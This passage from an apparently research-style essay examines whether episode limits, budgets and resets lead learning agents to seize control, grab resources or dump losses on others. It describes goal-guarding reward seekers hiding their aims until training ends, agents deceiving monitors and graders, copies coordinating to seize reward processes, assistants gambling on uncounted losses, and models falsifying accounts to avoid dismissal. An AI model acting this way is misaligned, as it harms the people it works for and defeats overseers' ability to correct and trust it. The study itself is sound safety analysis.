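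He also names ways goal-seeking can return, including reinforcement learning with extended interaction and what he calls the mimicry channel. Language models learn from text by and about people who want to stay alive and pursue power, and a suitable context can bring out the same patterns in the model. Presumably some of that text describes people who take things for themselves before they leave a job. A model could imitate them near the end of a run even if its objective doesn't reward it.

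Drexler's argument has a larger gap when applied to resources, because the absence of a survival drive removes one reason to gather them and leaves the reasons that come from the task. The agent with 20 steps in the opening example builds control because control raises its score, and it doesn't need any attachment to its own existence to do so. If someone asks an agent to run a business for a year, the task gives it a use for accounts, staff and computing power, and training for task performance would favour acquiring them.

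### What an agent that stops caring at the end would do

A "reward seeker" is a hypothetical model that wants reward for its own sake. An on-episode reward seeker cares only about its reward in the current episode. A beyond-episode reward seeker cares about reward for some larger self, such as every copy of the model that runs on the same weights.

An on-episode seeker fits the no-stake thesis almost perfectly. It loses nothing if its developer never releases it, because deployment would happen in other episodes. To gain from seizing power, it would have to succeed within its own episode or persuade agents in other episodes to help, and those agents would want something in return. A beyond-episode seeker has reason to be patient, and might behave well through months of testing so that later copies could benefit.

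It is an open question whether training produces models that care only about reward in the current episode or models that care about the reward of all their copies. Before reinforcement learning starts, a model has been trained on a lot of text that refers to an AI by one name, as if all its copies were a single individual, and developers often train a consistent character on top of that. Both could lead a model to think of "my reward" as the reward of all its copies. Reinforcement learning can push against this when episodes affect each other. Suppose a developer trains a model to honestly report, in a separate episode, any cheating it did in an earlier one. A model that cares about all its episodes has a reason to cover up the cheating so that the developer doesn't close the loophole, but it loses reward for the cover-up. Training would then either narrow the model's concern to the current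 episode or teach it to hide its wider concern until training is over, a strategy called "goal-guarding".

For near-future models that are reward seekers, one tentative set of estimates from 2026 puts 55% on on-episode seekers, 20% on beyond-episode seekers that don't guard their goals and 25% on beyond-episode seekers that do. That leaves 45% on models that care about what happens after the episode ends. The reasoning is that near-future models probably won't be good at goal-guarding, that their sense of self is easy to reshape, and that training will probably include some interaction between episodes. The figures rest on judgement, not measurement, and they don't cover how likely a model is to be a reward seeker at all.

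An agent that doesn't care what comes later is also harder to deter. For example, an agent might be able to add 5 to its reward by using another customer's credentials, but the developer will discover this a week later and withdraw the model. An on-episode seeker loses no reward from the withdrawal. A beyond-episode seeker that expects another 1,000 runs worth 10 each would lose 10,000, so it holds back if it thinks using the credentials carries more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of withdrawal. In this respect the beyond-episode seeker behaves better, as Olson's settled bandit did.

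The beyond-episode seeker's good behaviour is also harder to interpret, because it has the same reason to hold back in a safety test, whatever it intends to do once it can no longer lose its position. An on-episode seeker gains nothing from passing the test itself. If the test offers the same 5 points for the same theft, it should take them, and the developer finds out before release.

That advantage holds only for consequences outside the episode. An on-episode seeker still has good reason to deceive a monitor that can stop the run, or a grader who reads the log before deciding the reward. It is also unclear how such a model would behave in ordinary use, where usually nobody calculates a reward, though it might act as if someone did.

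### Long episodes and impatient graders

Carlsmith argues that the longer the training episodes, the more a model that cares only about reward within the episode resembles one that schemes for the long term. For example, a developer might train such a model on month-long episodes, so that training penalises it for ignoring consequences up to a month away. The model would have an incentive to join any effort to seize control of the reward process if the effort would pay off within the month.

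Suppose the agent in the opening example can earn at most 1 reward per step, and earns a fraction w of that by honest work. Seizing the reward process takes 10 steps, during which the agent earns nothing, and then guarantees the maximum. Seizing earns more than honest work if the horizon is longer than 10/(1 − w) steps. An agent that already earns 0.95 per step would need more than 200 steps, while an agent that earns 0.2 would need only 13. In this example, the incentive is strongest for an agent that is failing at its task. A developer who sets a very hard problem and allows plenty of time therefore creates the conditions for seizing, even if the agent cares only about reward within the episode.

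Even a month-long training episode has a cutoff. Carlsmith notes that no training process on Earth can penalise a model for ignoring the year five trillion, and that a model which gives up reward this month for the sake of that year will do worse in training unless it is deliberately playing along with training. He still suspects that long episodes make open-ended goals somewhat more likely. A model trained on them gets used to reasoning about distant consequences and becomes better at predicting them, and it could apply those habits to a goal with no end date. He also has a feeling, which he says he can't justify, that a model trained to care about a year is more likely than one trained to care about five minutes to end up caring about the indefinite future.

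Short episodes don't rule out long-term aims either, because developers may use them to teach such aims. A company that wants a model to maximise profit over the next year can't run thousands of year-long episodes, but it can have someone judge each week whether the model's actions look good for next year's profit, and reward the model accordingly. Carlsmith argues in *Two concepts of an episode* that if the judge is good enough, the policy that earns the most reward may be one that really aims at long-term profit. He still calls such a goal "beyond-episode", since the training signal never depends on what happens next year. He also warns that such judgements are noisy. A judge may be able to tell that the company is likely to prosper in three years but not whether the plan harms other people, so training can't easily separate the goal the developer wanted from a similar one.

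This kind of grading undermines the 15-step threshold even for a pure on-episode seeker. The threshold exists because taking control earns no reward until it is complete. If a grader sees the agent acquiring customers, data and computing power, and gives credit now for what they should bring next year, the agent is rewarded before those resources produce anything. An agent with one week to run then has a reason to gather resources even though it will never use them.

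### How a one-step learner comes to invest

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), discussed earlier through Carlsmith's summary, provides the most direct evidence that a nominally short objective can produce longer-sighted behaviour. In the experiment, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self, cooperating or defecting at each step. Defecting earns half a point more now but loses a full point at the next step. The discount factor γ is set to 0, so an agent that follows its stated objective should always defect.

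Plain training produced agents that did not cooperate. Some agents did cooperate when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, without changing the rewards or the discount factor. This method runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that happens to cooperate benefits at later steps, so it scores well and gets copied, even though its own learning rule ignores everything after the present step. Cooperation was more common with larger populations and more frequent copying.

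Part of the explanation is that the outer process selects over a longer period than each learner does. But cooperation also appeared when the copying took place after every step, and the researchers found a further cause in Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. If the agent's previous move were equally likely to be either one, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2. But an agent that mostly repeats its last move usually defects after defecting, which pays −1/2, and cooperates after cooperating, which pays 0. Its estimate for cooperation can then be as high as its estimate for defection, so it keeps cooperating. In three of five runs (Carlsmith's retelling says two), the agent went on cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time.

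In this game, "cooperating" means giving something up now for a later benefit that the objective doesn't count. Building control and leaving fish in the lake both fit that description. Anything that makes a supposedly myopic agent invest in the future would therefore make a short horizon less effective at protecting people from power-seeking, and also less likely to lead to plunder.

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news recommender, which could raise its accuracy either by predicting clicks better or by making its readership easier to predict. Population-based training made the readers' interests and the mix of readers shift faster. The effect appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, and less accurate ones caused less shift than the baseline did. If that pattern carries over to other systems, a developer who tests a weak model could miss the problem.

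Their remedy was to rotate learners through separate copies of the environment, so that a learner that gives up reward to improve its environment has moved on before the benefit arrives. In the prisoner's dilemma, this brought cooperation down to nearly the baseline level, though it still reached 20% with ten learners and copying at every step. The rotation didn't work well in the recommender.

In systems this small, setting γ to 0 in the training code doesn't guarantee one-step behaviour. Developers of large models run something like an outer loop when they compare several training runs and keep the best, but they choose among far fewer candidates than the experiments did.

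### Copies that count each other

A model can also act for the future without any outer selection, by reasoning about agents like itself. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives another version of its button example, in which pressing gives an agent +1 now and gives the agent in the next episode −10. If every agent presses, each one after the first ends up with −9, whereas each gets 0 if none presses. An agent that cares only about its own episode may still refrain if it expects its predecessor to have reasoned exactly as it does, because its own refraining is then evidence that its predecessor refrained too. An agent that counts only what its own choice causes would press, since its predecessor has already acted. But according to the essay, agents of this kind do worse in many such problems, so they would have reason to turn themselves into agents that cooperate.

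A model that values its copies' reward directly has a simpler reason to invest. Suppose it has 1,000 consecutive runs of ten steps each, in an environment that nobody resets. If the first run spends its ten steps building control and leaves the result where the others can find it, it loses 10 units of reward and each of the other 999 gains 20. No run is long enough to justify building control for its own reward, but together the runs gain almost 20,000. Resetting the environment between runs would remove the incentive by destroying the control. Clearing the model's memory would remove the incentive only if later runs then failed to find what the first one had left.

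Copies that run at the same time can shorten the delay. If ten agents can split the ten steps of building between them, they finish in one step. With a horizon of only two steps, each agent then earns 0 and 3 instead of 1 and 1, so each gains even if it cares only about its own reward. But the plan needs all ten agents. One that builds while the others keep working gets 0 and then 1, which is worse than not building, so each will join only if it is confident that the others will. Copies of one model, with the same weights and similar instructions, may have good reason to be confident. An operator who relies on short runs to keep agents from gathering power therefore has to consider how many agents can work together, as well as how long each one runs.

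## Does the prospect of being cut off make an agent careless of losses?

In the harvesting and control examples, the run ended at a set time whatever the agent did. Many runs can also end early because of the agent's own losses. An operator may stop a trading agent when its account is empty, and a user may give up on a chatbot that has repeatedly annoyed them. The agent then misses whatever it could have earned later, which gives it a reason to be careful. But it may also escape part of the loss that ended the run, if its score stops falling at that point and someone else bears the rest.

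Daniel Jarne Ornia and colleagues at the University of Oxford analyse both effects in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*. Their model extends the survival bandit, which Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022) studied in *The Survival Bandit Problem*. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a player repeatedly chooses among options with random payoffs. In the survival version, the player also has a budget and must stop when it runs out.

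Each reward R raises or lowers the agent's budget b. The budget can't fall below zero, so a loss larger than the budget costs the agent only what it has left. The reward that counts for the agent is therefore

max(−b, R)

If an agent with a budget of 10 causes a loss of 100, it records a loss of only 10. This is limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they put into a company. The principal, the person the agent works for, may still bear the other 90.

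The value of having a budget b then splits into two terms:

v(b) = E[max(−b, R)] + Σ P(b′ | b) × v′(b′)

The first term is the expected reward at this step, with losses cut off at the budget. The second adds up the reward the agent can expect afterwards, where b′ is the next budget and v′ is the value of that budget with one fewer step left. The sum covers only budgets above zero because an agent at zero earns nothing more. The first term favours gambles with very large losses that are cut off at the budget, while the second favours keeping the budget above zero.

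### The assistant with one answer left

The paper's main example is an AI assistant whose budget is its user's goodwill. A satisfied user adds 10, a neutral one adds 1, a dissatisfied one subtracts 20 and a very dissatisfied one subtracts 100. If goodwill reaches zero, the user ends the conversation. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer, or give an extreme one that goes into great depth. Suppose it has a budget of 10 and one answer left.

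| Choice | What can happen | True expected reward | Expected reward the agent counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The agent picks the extreme answer, although the moderate one is better for its principal, and the whole difference comes from losses that the agent doesn't count. The extreme answer has a 5% chance of an uncounted loss of 90 units, or 4.5 on average, while the moderate answer's uncounted loss averages 1. This fits the definition of extraction used so far, because the agent scores more by leaving losses to someone else, even though it takes nothing from a stock.

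The known end doesn't by itself make the agent careless of losses. With one answer left, an agent that had to count the full loss of 100 would choose the moderate answer, as its principal would. A large budget has the same effect, because the agent then bears the loss. The extreme answer scores higher at that point only if the budget is below 50.

At the last step, the agent's best expected reward is highest when it has the least goodwill to lose. It is about 9.5 with almost none left, 9 with a budget of 10, and 7 with a budget of 50 or more.

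### Why more time makes the agent cautious

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that, with a large enough budget, an agent's best choice is the action with the highest true expected reward. The budget that guarantees this falls as the end approaches, because fewer losses can pile up in the time left.

An agent with a small budget and a long horizon tends to prefer safety. One theorem shows that the agent takes the safest action, even though another would earn more, if the safest action raises its chance of surviving the next step by enough. The required increase depends on how much reward the agent gives up and how much its future depends on its budget. With a longer horizon, the agent has more future reward to protect, so a smaller increase is enough. The paper's argument for this last point is informal and assumes that an agent with a low budget can usually recover within a few steps, so that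 a poor start makes little difference in the long run.

In a companion theorem, the agent prefers the action that gives it the best chance of surviving the whole run if the increase in that chance, multiplied by the budget it would otherwise lose, is at least as large as the extra return from riskier actions.

The preference reverses when the budget is small and the end is near. The agent then chooses by upside, the expected reward from good outcomes alone, and ignores how bad the bad outcomes are. The extreme answer's upside is 9.5, compared with 9 for the moderate answer and 1 for the question. The theorem applies when this difference in upside outweighs the current budget and the value of surviving. Survival is worth nothing at the last step, so the condition always holds there if the budget is close to zero.

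Each of these agents maximises expected reward and has no separate preference for risk or safety. The rule that ends the run makes it look risk-seeking in one situation and risk-averse in another.

In the assistant example, the agent becomes cautious only at surprisingly long horizons. Jarne Ornia and colleagues plot its best choice for different budgets and horizons. With a short horizon and a low budget, the agent gives the extreme answer. Once the horizon reaches somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds, it instead asks for more detail to build up goodwill slowly. If the budget is above 20, it eventually moves to the moderate answer as the horizon grows.

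With a budget of 20 or less, the moderate answer is never best, however long the horizon. A single dissatisfied reply would end the conversation just as surely as a very dissatisfied one, so only the chance of failure matters, and the extreme answer fails half as often as the moderate one. The agent's choice is therefore between giving the extreme answer and asking more questions.

An agent with a budget of 11 can reach 21 in one round by giving an extreme answer, with a 5% risk of ending the conversation, or safely in ten rounds by asking questions. Asking questions takes nine more rounds, each worth about 7 later on, so the agent forgoes about 60. The extreme answer loses, on average, 5% of everything the agent could still earn. Questions therefore become the better choice only when the future is worth about 1,240, or roughly 180 rounds. If the extreme answer failed half the time, fewer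 than 20 rounds would be enough. In the paper's general rule, the number of extra steps needed to make the safer action best is roughly proportional to the value at stake divided by the safer action's survival advantage.

Frequent shutdowns for reasons unrelated to the agent's conduct weaken this caution, because the prospect of termination makes an agent careful only when careful conduct can prevent it. Suppose the operator has a 10% chance of ending the conversation after any round, however well it is going. The expected value of future rounds is then only about 70, and a 5% risk of losing them reduces it by 3.5. The agent would give up about 8 now by asking a question instead of giving the extreme answer. It therefore keeps giving extreme answers while its budget is low, even if the conversation has no fixed end.

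The caution isn't always good for the principal either. An agent that asks questions for ten rounds earns the principal 1 per round, when moderate answers would earn an average of 7. Jarne Ornia and colleagues found similar results in a problem with ten randomly generated actions and outcomes from −20 to 20. In short runs, agents with low budgets earned more by their own count than an agent that repeatedly took the best action with no budget rule, because some of their losses weren't counted. In longer runs, they earned less than that agent because they played safe.

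Outside this model, *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports that language-model agents nearly always went to fetch a treasure when the route was safe but often abandoned the task when it threatened their survival. Adding one sentence telling them they were players in a simulation changed this behaviour markedly, though by how much varied between models.

An agent that wants to keep running might try to do so by falsifying the accounts to hide its losses. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) tested for this by telling models that they would be dismissed if the company kept losing money.

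### Why a larger penalty can fail

A designer who saw the extreme answer go wrong might raise the penalty for a very dissatisfied user from 100 to 1,000. The true expected reward of the extreme answer would fall from 4.5 to −40.5. But an agent with a budget of 10 would still count the loss as 10, because a penalty affects it only up to the size of its budget. It would still calculate an expected reward of 9, so it would choose the same answer.

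Lawyers call this the judgment-proof problem. Someone without enough assets to compensate their victims has little to fear from a larger award of damages. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes compulsory insurance as the standard remedy, since premiums priced to the risk make the person pay for expected losses in advance. The insurance has to be compulsory because people have no reason to insure against losses they will never have to pay. In the assistant example, a premium would deduct 4.5 from the agent's score for the extreme answer and 1 for the moderate one, leaving scores of 4.5 and 7. The agent would then choose the moderate answer, as its principal wants.

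That remedy requires the designer to know which action the agent took and how risky it was. In Jarne Ornia and colleagues' paper, the principal sees only outcomes and the budget, and can change only the reward attached to each outcome. They prove that the principal can still rule out a bad outcome if the agent has another action that shares no possible outcomes with the action that might cause it. The principal raises the reward for the alternative's outcomes until the agent prefers that action.

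Asking for more detail is such an action, because it always leaves the user neutral, which the extreme answer never does. Adding more than 8 to the reward for a neutral user makes asking the best choice at a budget of 10. This prevents the disaster, but the principal receives a result worth 1 instead of a gamble worth 4.5 on average. The fix is worthwhile only if the disaster is worse for the principal than the original figures reflect.

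Increasing the agent's reward for satisfying users would raise the extreme answer's score slightly more than the moderate answer's, because the extreme answer satisfies users more often. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that without the question, the principal could not rule out a very dissatisfied user when the budget is low. This seems slightly too strong. With a budget of 10 and one answer left, the principal could give the agent +1 for a *dissatisfied* user instead of −20. The moderate answer would then score 9.1 and the extreme one 9. But few designers would want to reward an assistant for dissatisfying users, and the example does not contradict their theorem, which gives a sufficient condition for a solution to exist without showing that the condition is necessary.

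Penalties can work well when the agent counts them in full. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, penalise unsafe trajectories heavily and prove that an optimal agent avoids unsafe states, provided it can foresee the danger within a fairly short planning horizon. *ROSARL* (2023) derives the smallest penalty that makes an optimal agent minimise its chance of reaching an unsafe state. Neither result helps if a budget cuts the penalty short. The designer can often prevent this by writing training code that records the full −100 after the conversation has ended.

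Penalties that an agent can't avoid while it keeps running create a different problem, because they can give it a reason to end early. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) considers an idealised agent that knows how its environment behaves and receives no reward after it ends. This agent avoids actions that would certainly end it if rewards are never negative, but seeks them out if rewards are always negative. For example, an agent that expects to lose 1 at each of the next 20 steps does better to accept a single loss of 5 and stop.

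### What the theory assumes

The agents in these calculations know the probability and reward of every outcome, and they find the best policy exactly. A real assistant would have to guess how likely a user is to leave. It might overestimate that risk and become timid, or never notice that large losses stop counting. The theorems describe an incentive and don't cover what an agent learns from experience, so experiments would have to test whether training produces end effects without any budget.

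The model also has only one resource, reward, which the agent both maximises and needs to keep running. This fits a trading account, where profits both count as success and postpone bankruptcy, but not a language model's allowance of text, which shrinks however well the work goes. A single budget can't represent an agent with plenty of money but little time, or with one user's trust but not another's. Jarne Ornia and colleagues acknowledge these simplifications.

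### Do language models reason this way?

The paper's appendix includes a smaller gamble for language models. A player starts with $1 and chooses between two coins in each round. The silver coin always pays $1. The golden coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability, for an average payoff of $0. Play stops if the player runs out of money. The models must say which coin a rational player should choose in the first round to get the highest expected return.

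With one round left and $1 in hand, the golden coin has an expected value of $4.50 if the player can lose no more than that $1, compared with $1 for the silver coin. Over three rounds, gold's advantage nearly disappears. Starting with gold gives an average final balance of about $6.88, compared with $6.50 for silver. The silver figure assumes that the player gambles later, so even a player who fully exploits limited liability loses little by starting with silver. Over ten rounds, starting with silver is better, at $11 against $10.

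Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave the three-round and ten-round versions to three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and to two models without that step.

| Model | Three rounds, told to take its time | Three rounds, told to answer fast | Ten rounds, told to take its time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Gold | Silver | Silver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gold | Silver | Silver |
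| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gold | Silver | Silver |
| GPT-4o | Silver | No answer printed | Silver |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Silver | No answer printed | Silver |

The choices match what the theory predicts for agents that can do the calculation. They also suggest that more reasoning can make a model more willing to exploit a truncated loss. But the paper prints only one answer per model and prompt, and the researchers say they did not aim for statistically significant results.

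The models' explanations support the theory less well than their choices do. OpenAI's o3 wrote that bankruptcy "caps the downside at $0", and Gemini 2.5 Pro worked backwards from the last round with losses stopping at zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also chose gold, but it wrote that a loss would leave it with −$9 and justified the gamble by the larger bankroll it might win. In the ten-round game, Gemini ignored the limit on losses that it applied in the other version. It reached the right answer by counting the full $10 loss, and put the return from starting with gold at $4.50, when it is $9 if losses stop at zero.

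The prompt's wording may explain part of this. It requires the player to "pay up" $10 after a bad flip but leaves unclear whether the player still owes the rest after going broke. If the debt remains, silver is always the better choice. The game also doesn't identify anyone who would bear the unpaid $9. A model that chooses gold is relying on a profitable reading of the rules, which is weaker evidence of carelessness than choosing a gamble after being told it will hurt the person it works for.

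More recent evidence suggests that models play more cautiously when their budgets are small. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, play no-limit poker. They cut one player's chips from 1,000 to 500 or 100 while the other players kept theirs, and ran each condition ten times. Most models entered fewer hands when they were short of chips. GPT-5.4 still entered a fairly large share but raised less often when it had only 100 chips, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's play hardly changed.

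The poker results don't contradict the coin results, because poker lacks two features that make the gamble attractive in theory. The models weren't told how many hands remained, so they had no known end to exploit. And a poker player with 100 chips can lose at most 100 and win at most 100 from any one opponent, so a small stack limits the gain as well as the loss.

Models can also gamble heavily for reasons unrelated to limited liability. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), prompts that gave six models a goal raised their bankruptcy rates. In an investment game with fixed stakes, bankruptcies rose from 5.8% to 46.5% as the stake limit went from $10 to $70, though larger bets would empty an account sooner even with no change in the models' attitude to risk. An experimenter would have to keep the gamble the same and vary only who pays when the budget runs out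 to separate carelessness about losses from a general readiness to bet.

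## Do agents trained by reinforcement learning exploit the end of an episode?

The calculations above give agents the best policy from the start. An agent in training has to find its policy by trial and error, and it might never learn to treat the last step differently. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) found that trained agents do learn this, provided they have information about how much time is left. The researchers were trying to correct a technical mistake in how time limits are handled, not studying resource extraction, but their small simulated tasks clearly demonstrate learned end effects.

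### Saving the costly move for last

The simplest example, the Last Moment problem, has two states. The agent starts in state A and can either stay there for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B is a trap, with a penalty of 1 at every later step. In a ten-step episode, an agent that jumps at the first step gets 1 and then loses 9, for a total of −8. Jumping at the ninth step gives a total of 0, and jumping at the tenth gives 1 because the episode ends before any penalty. The best policy is therefore to wait nine steps and then jump. If state B outlasted the episode, the later penalties would fall on whoever was there next.

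An agent that can't observe the remaining time can't learn this policy. State A looks the same at step 1 and at step 10, so the agent must treat them alike. If it always jumps, it jumps immediately. If it jumps at random, it is more likely to jump too early than at the right step, and in any episode of three or more steps it does better never to jump. Researchers call it state aliasing when situations that need different actions look identical to the agent. Pardo and colleagues solve this problem by adding the remaining time to what the agent observes, which they call time-awareness.

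In the Queue of Cars problem, a driver stuck behind slow traffic has to reach an exit nine slots ahead, and the only reward is 1 for reaching it. At each time step, waiting in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car forward one slot. Overtaking has an 80% chance, but also a 10% chance of a collision, which ends the episode. When the car is one slot from the exit with plenty of time left, the driver should wait, because the car will get there eventually. With two time steps left, waiting once and then overtaking if necessary succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 88% for trying to overtake straight away. With one time step left, overtaking succeeds 80% of the time and waiting 50%.

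Pardo and colleagues trained agents on this task with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning method. The agent that saw the clock learned to switch between waiting and overtaking as its time and distance changed. Agents without the clock learned a fixed mixture of the two for each position, and the mixture varied between training runs. A collision at the last step does not reduce the agent's reward, since failing to move would also have earned zero, and the reward does not include the harm to the oncoming driver.

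The same thing happened with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and a bonus for staying upright. Falling ends the episode. In episodes of 300 steps, the agent with a clock learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before time ran out, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". The lunge gains distance, and the episode ends before the resulting fall can reduce the reward. Like the five-step agent in the harvesting model, this agent behaves well until the end. The agent without a clock didn't learn to lunge. With a discount factor of 1, its training became very unstable, and it could end up standing still to collect the bonus.

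Giving an agent a clock can also make it do less. In another task, an agent on a grid has three steps to reach one of two goals, worth 50 and 20, and each move subtracts 1 from its reward. The agent with a clock went to the nearest goal when it had time to get there and otherwise stayed where it was. The agent without one always headed for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't arrive in time. This fits the no-stake thesis, since the agent with a clock didn't move toward a reward it had no time to reach. But Pardo and colleagues point out that the best policy here doesn't require a clock. The agent without one moved when it should have stayed because its training counted the value of squares it had no time to reach.

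Across 19 simulated control tasks, giving PPO the remaining time often improved its scores, especially with a discount factor of 1. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) separately found that including the remaining time in the value function, the agent's estimate of future reward, helped.

An agent may be able to tell how far into an episode it is even if its observations don't include the time. Pardo and colleagues note that a robot's distance from its starting point gives a clue, and that remembering earlier observations may partly compensate for not being given the time. If every episode has the same length, the agent can tell when the end is near by counting its steps.

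### Treating a timeout as an interruption

Researchers often stop an episode for convenience, although the task has no end. For example, they may want a robot that can walk indefinitely, but restart it every few hundred steps so that it experiences varied situations. If the training program records each timeout as a real ending, the robot learns that nothing after the timeout matters.

Pardo and colleagues' remedy is partial-episode bootstrapping. "Bootstrapping" here means using the agent's own estimate of future reward as part of the target it learns from. After a step that earns a reward r and leads to a state s′, the target is

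r, if the environment itself ended the episode (the robot fell)

r + γv(s′), otherwise, including when time ran out

where v(s′) is the agent's estimate of the reward still to come from s′. A timeout then counts as an interruption, and the agent gets credit for the state it has reached.

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it keeps hopping. With a γ of 0.99, a robot still hopping when time runs out has about 100 of discounted reward ahead. If a lunge at the last step earns 5 extra but leaves the robot about to fall, the ordinary method counts the lunge as a gain of 5, while bootstrapping counts it as a loss of about 94.

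With this change, Hopper agents trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In the main comparison, Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper and a two-legged walker on 300-step episodes and tested them for up to a million steps. The agents with bootstrapping did much better than standard PPO, even when standard PPO trained on 1,000-step episodes. In a task where the agent pushes a cube to a series of targets, training on 50-step episodes was enough for the agent to perform well for 1,000 steps.

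Short training episodes don't necessarily produce a short-horizon agent. A Hopper agent trained on 300-step episodes can learn to lunge at the end or to hop on indefinitely, depending on whether training bootstraps at the timeout, by counting the reward expected after it, and whether the agent sees the time remaining. Pardo and colleagues changed both between the two agents, so the comparison doesn't show how an agent with both bootstrapping and a visible clock would behave.

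Bootstrapping in effect gives the agent a learned terminal value. It works only if the agent's estimates are reliable, so the agent must have explored enough of the environment. Pardo and colleagues suggest starting episodes from varied positions to help with exploration. The estimates also cover only the agent's own future reward. If a Hopper's lunge damaged the floor without affecting its hopping, bootstrapping would give it no reason to stop.

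A battery is a resource that an agent can run down before an episode ends. *Reinforcement learning based demand charge minimization using energy storage* (2024) trains a battery controller on one-day episodes that start at midnight with an empty battery. The best policy for a single day is to finish empty, since the building could have used or sold any energy left over. But the paper notes that this can waste money, because the owner may sell energy at the end of one day and buy it back at a higher price the next morning.

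*Optimal Hour-Ahead Bidding in the Real-Time Electricity Market with Battery Storage* (2014) describes a way to avoid this, using a related planning method. The planner first solves the problem with leftover energy valued at zero, which gives an estimate of what each starting charge is worth. It then uses that estimate as the value of leftover energy and solves the problem again, repeating this until the policy stops changing. In an informal trial, the battery no longer had to be empty at the end.

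### When a reset acts like a shorter horizon

Frequent resets of the environment need not make an agent short-sighted. In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026) returned agents to their starting point at random moments during training. The agents kept everything they learned, and training didn't count the return as a consequence of their actions. In simple grid tasks, moderate rates of resetting sped up learning without changing the policy the agents finally learned.

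Changing the discount factor did alter the best policy, but a lower one made the agent more cautious, which someone who accepts the extraction thesis might not expect. In one task, an agent has to get past a cliff while an occasional gust of wind pushes it towards the edge. A lower discount factor favoured a longer route well away from the cliff, because the distant goal counted for less while the penalty for falling, which could come within a few steps, still counted heavily. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which tests agents for unwanted side effects, says that agents with small discount factors overlook later losses but guard so hard against immediate ones that they often get stuck.

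Resets do shorten the horizon when the agent's objective treats them as part of the environment. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026) models two foragers whose patch of food has a fixed chance of running out at each step, after which they start again on a fresh one. The paper proves that this only shortens the game's effective horizon. If the discount factor is 0.99 and the chance of a fresh start is 10% per step, the effective discount factor is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, which is below the 0.909 at which the agent in the harvesting model starts to strip its stock.

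### What automatic resets hide from the learner

Most simulators restore the environment automatically between episodes, but with a real robot a person often has to do it. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) describes a method meant to reduce that work by training two policies that take turns. A forward policy attempts the task, and a reset policy tries to put everything back. Before each action by the forward policy, the program checks the reset policy's estimate of how well it could recover afterwards. If the estimate is too low, the program blocks the action and the reset policy takes over. The program calls for a manual reset only after the reset policy has failed a set number of times.

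One example from Eysenbach and colleagues is a small grid with two goals. The agent can leave one of them, but the other is a dead end that it needs outside help to leave. The forward policy has no preference between them because its reward is the same either way. The reset policy learns to keep the agent out of the dead end. An automatic reset after every episode would have hidden from the agent that one goal leaves it stuck. Eysenbach and colleagues argue from the burden of manual resets and don't make this point about hidden damage, but it follows from their example.

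The method also reduced the number of manual resets. In a simple grid task, raising the threshold for blocking an action from 0 to 0.4 cut resets by 78% without making the agent take longer to solve the task. A simulated arm that pushes a puck reached the same final reward as the standard method with half as many resets. A simulated cheetah running on top of a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets as the standard method and earned substantially more reward.

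Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state or a similar one. Their method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. They ran all the experiments in simulation.

Later work confirms that learning without resets is difficult. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced a benchmark of simulated tasks with few resets and found that existing methods struggled as outside help decreased. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) considers agents that can request resets during training but not after deployment, and proposes judging a learning method by both the number of resets it uses and the reward it loses.

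Removing the resets doesn't necessarily produce a more careful agent, however, because an agent that ruins its only environment early in training can't practise doing better. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) compared agents trained with and without resets on tasks where some mistakes couldn't be undone. In one, a robot arm moves objects around a table and can knock them out of reach. As the researchers moved the targets closer to the edge, the share of test runs in which the agent without resets got permanently stuck rose from 10% to 95%. The agent with resets never got stuck. When the researchers added a shelf that caught falling objects within the arm's reach, the agent without resets no longer got stuck either, even though objects left the table just as often.

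The success of the agents with resets also shows that resets hide only some kinds of damage. An object on the floor earns no reward for the rest of the episode, so an agent has reason to keep it on the table even if a reset will bring it back. Resets hide damage that doesn't reduce the agent's reward before the episode ends. Another task in the benchmark is closer to this case. It involves a four-legged robot whose joints lock permanently if it overworks its motors. The agents with resets started afresh before their joints failed, so they had no chance to learn the eventual effect of overworking the motors.

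### Experiments on shared resources

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known experiment on learning agents that share a resource. Agents move around a map and earn reward by collecting apples. An apple is more likely to grow back if there are others nearby. The chance per step is 10% when there are more than four and 1% when there are only one or two. If the agents take every apple in an area, none grow back there until the whole map resets at the end of the 1,000-step episode.

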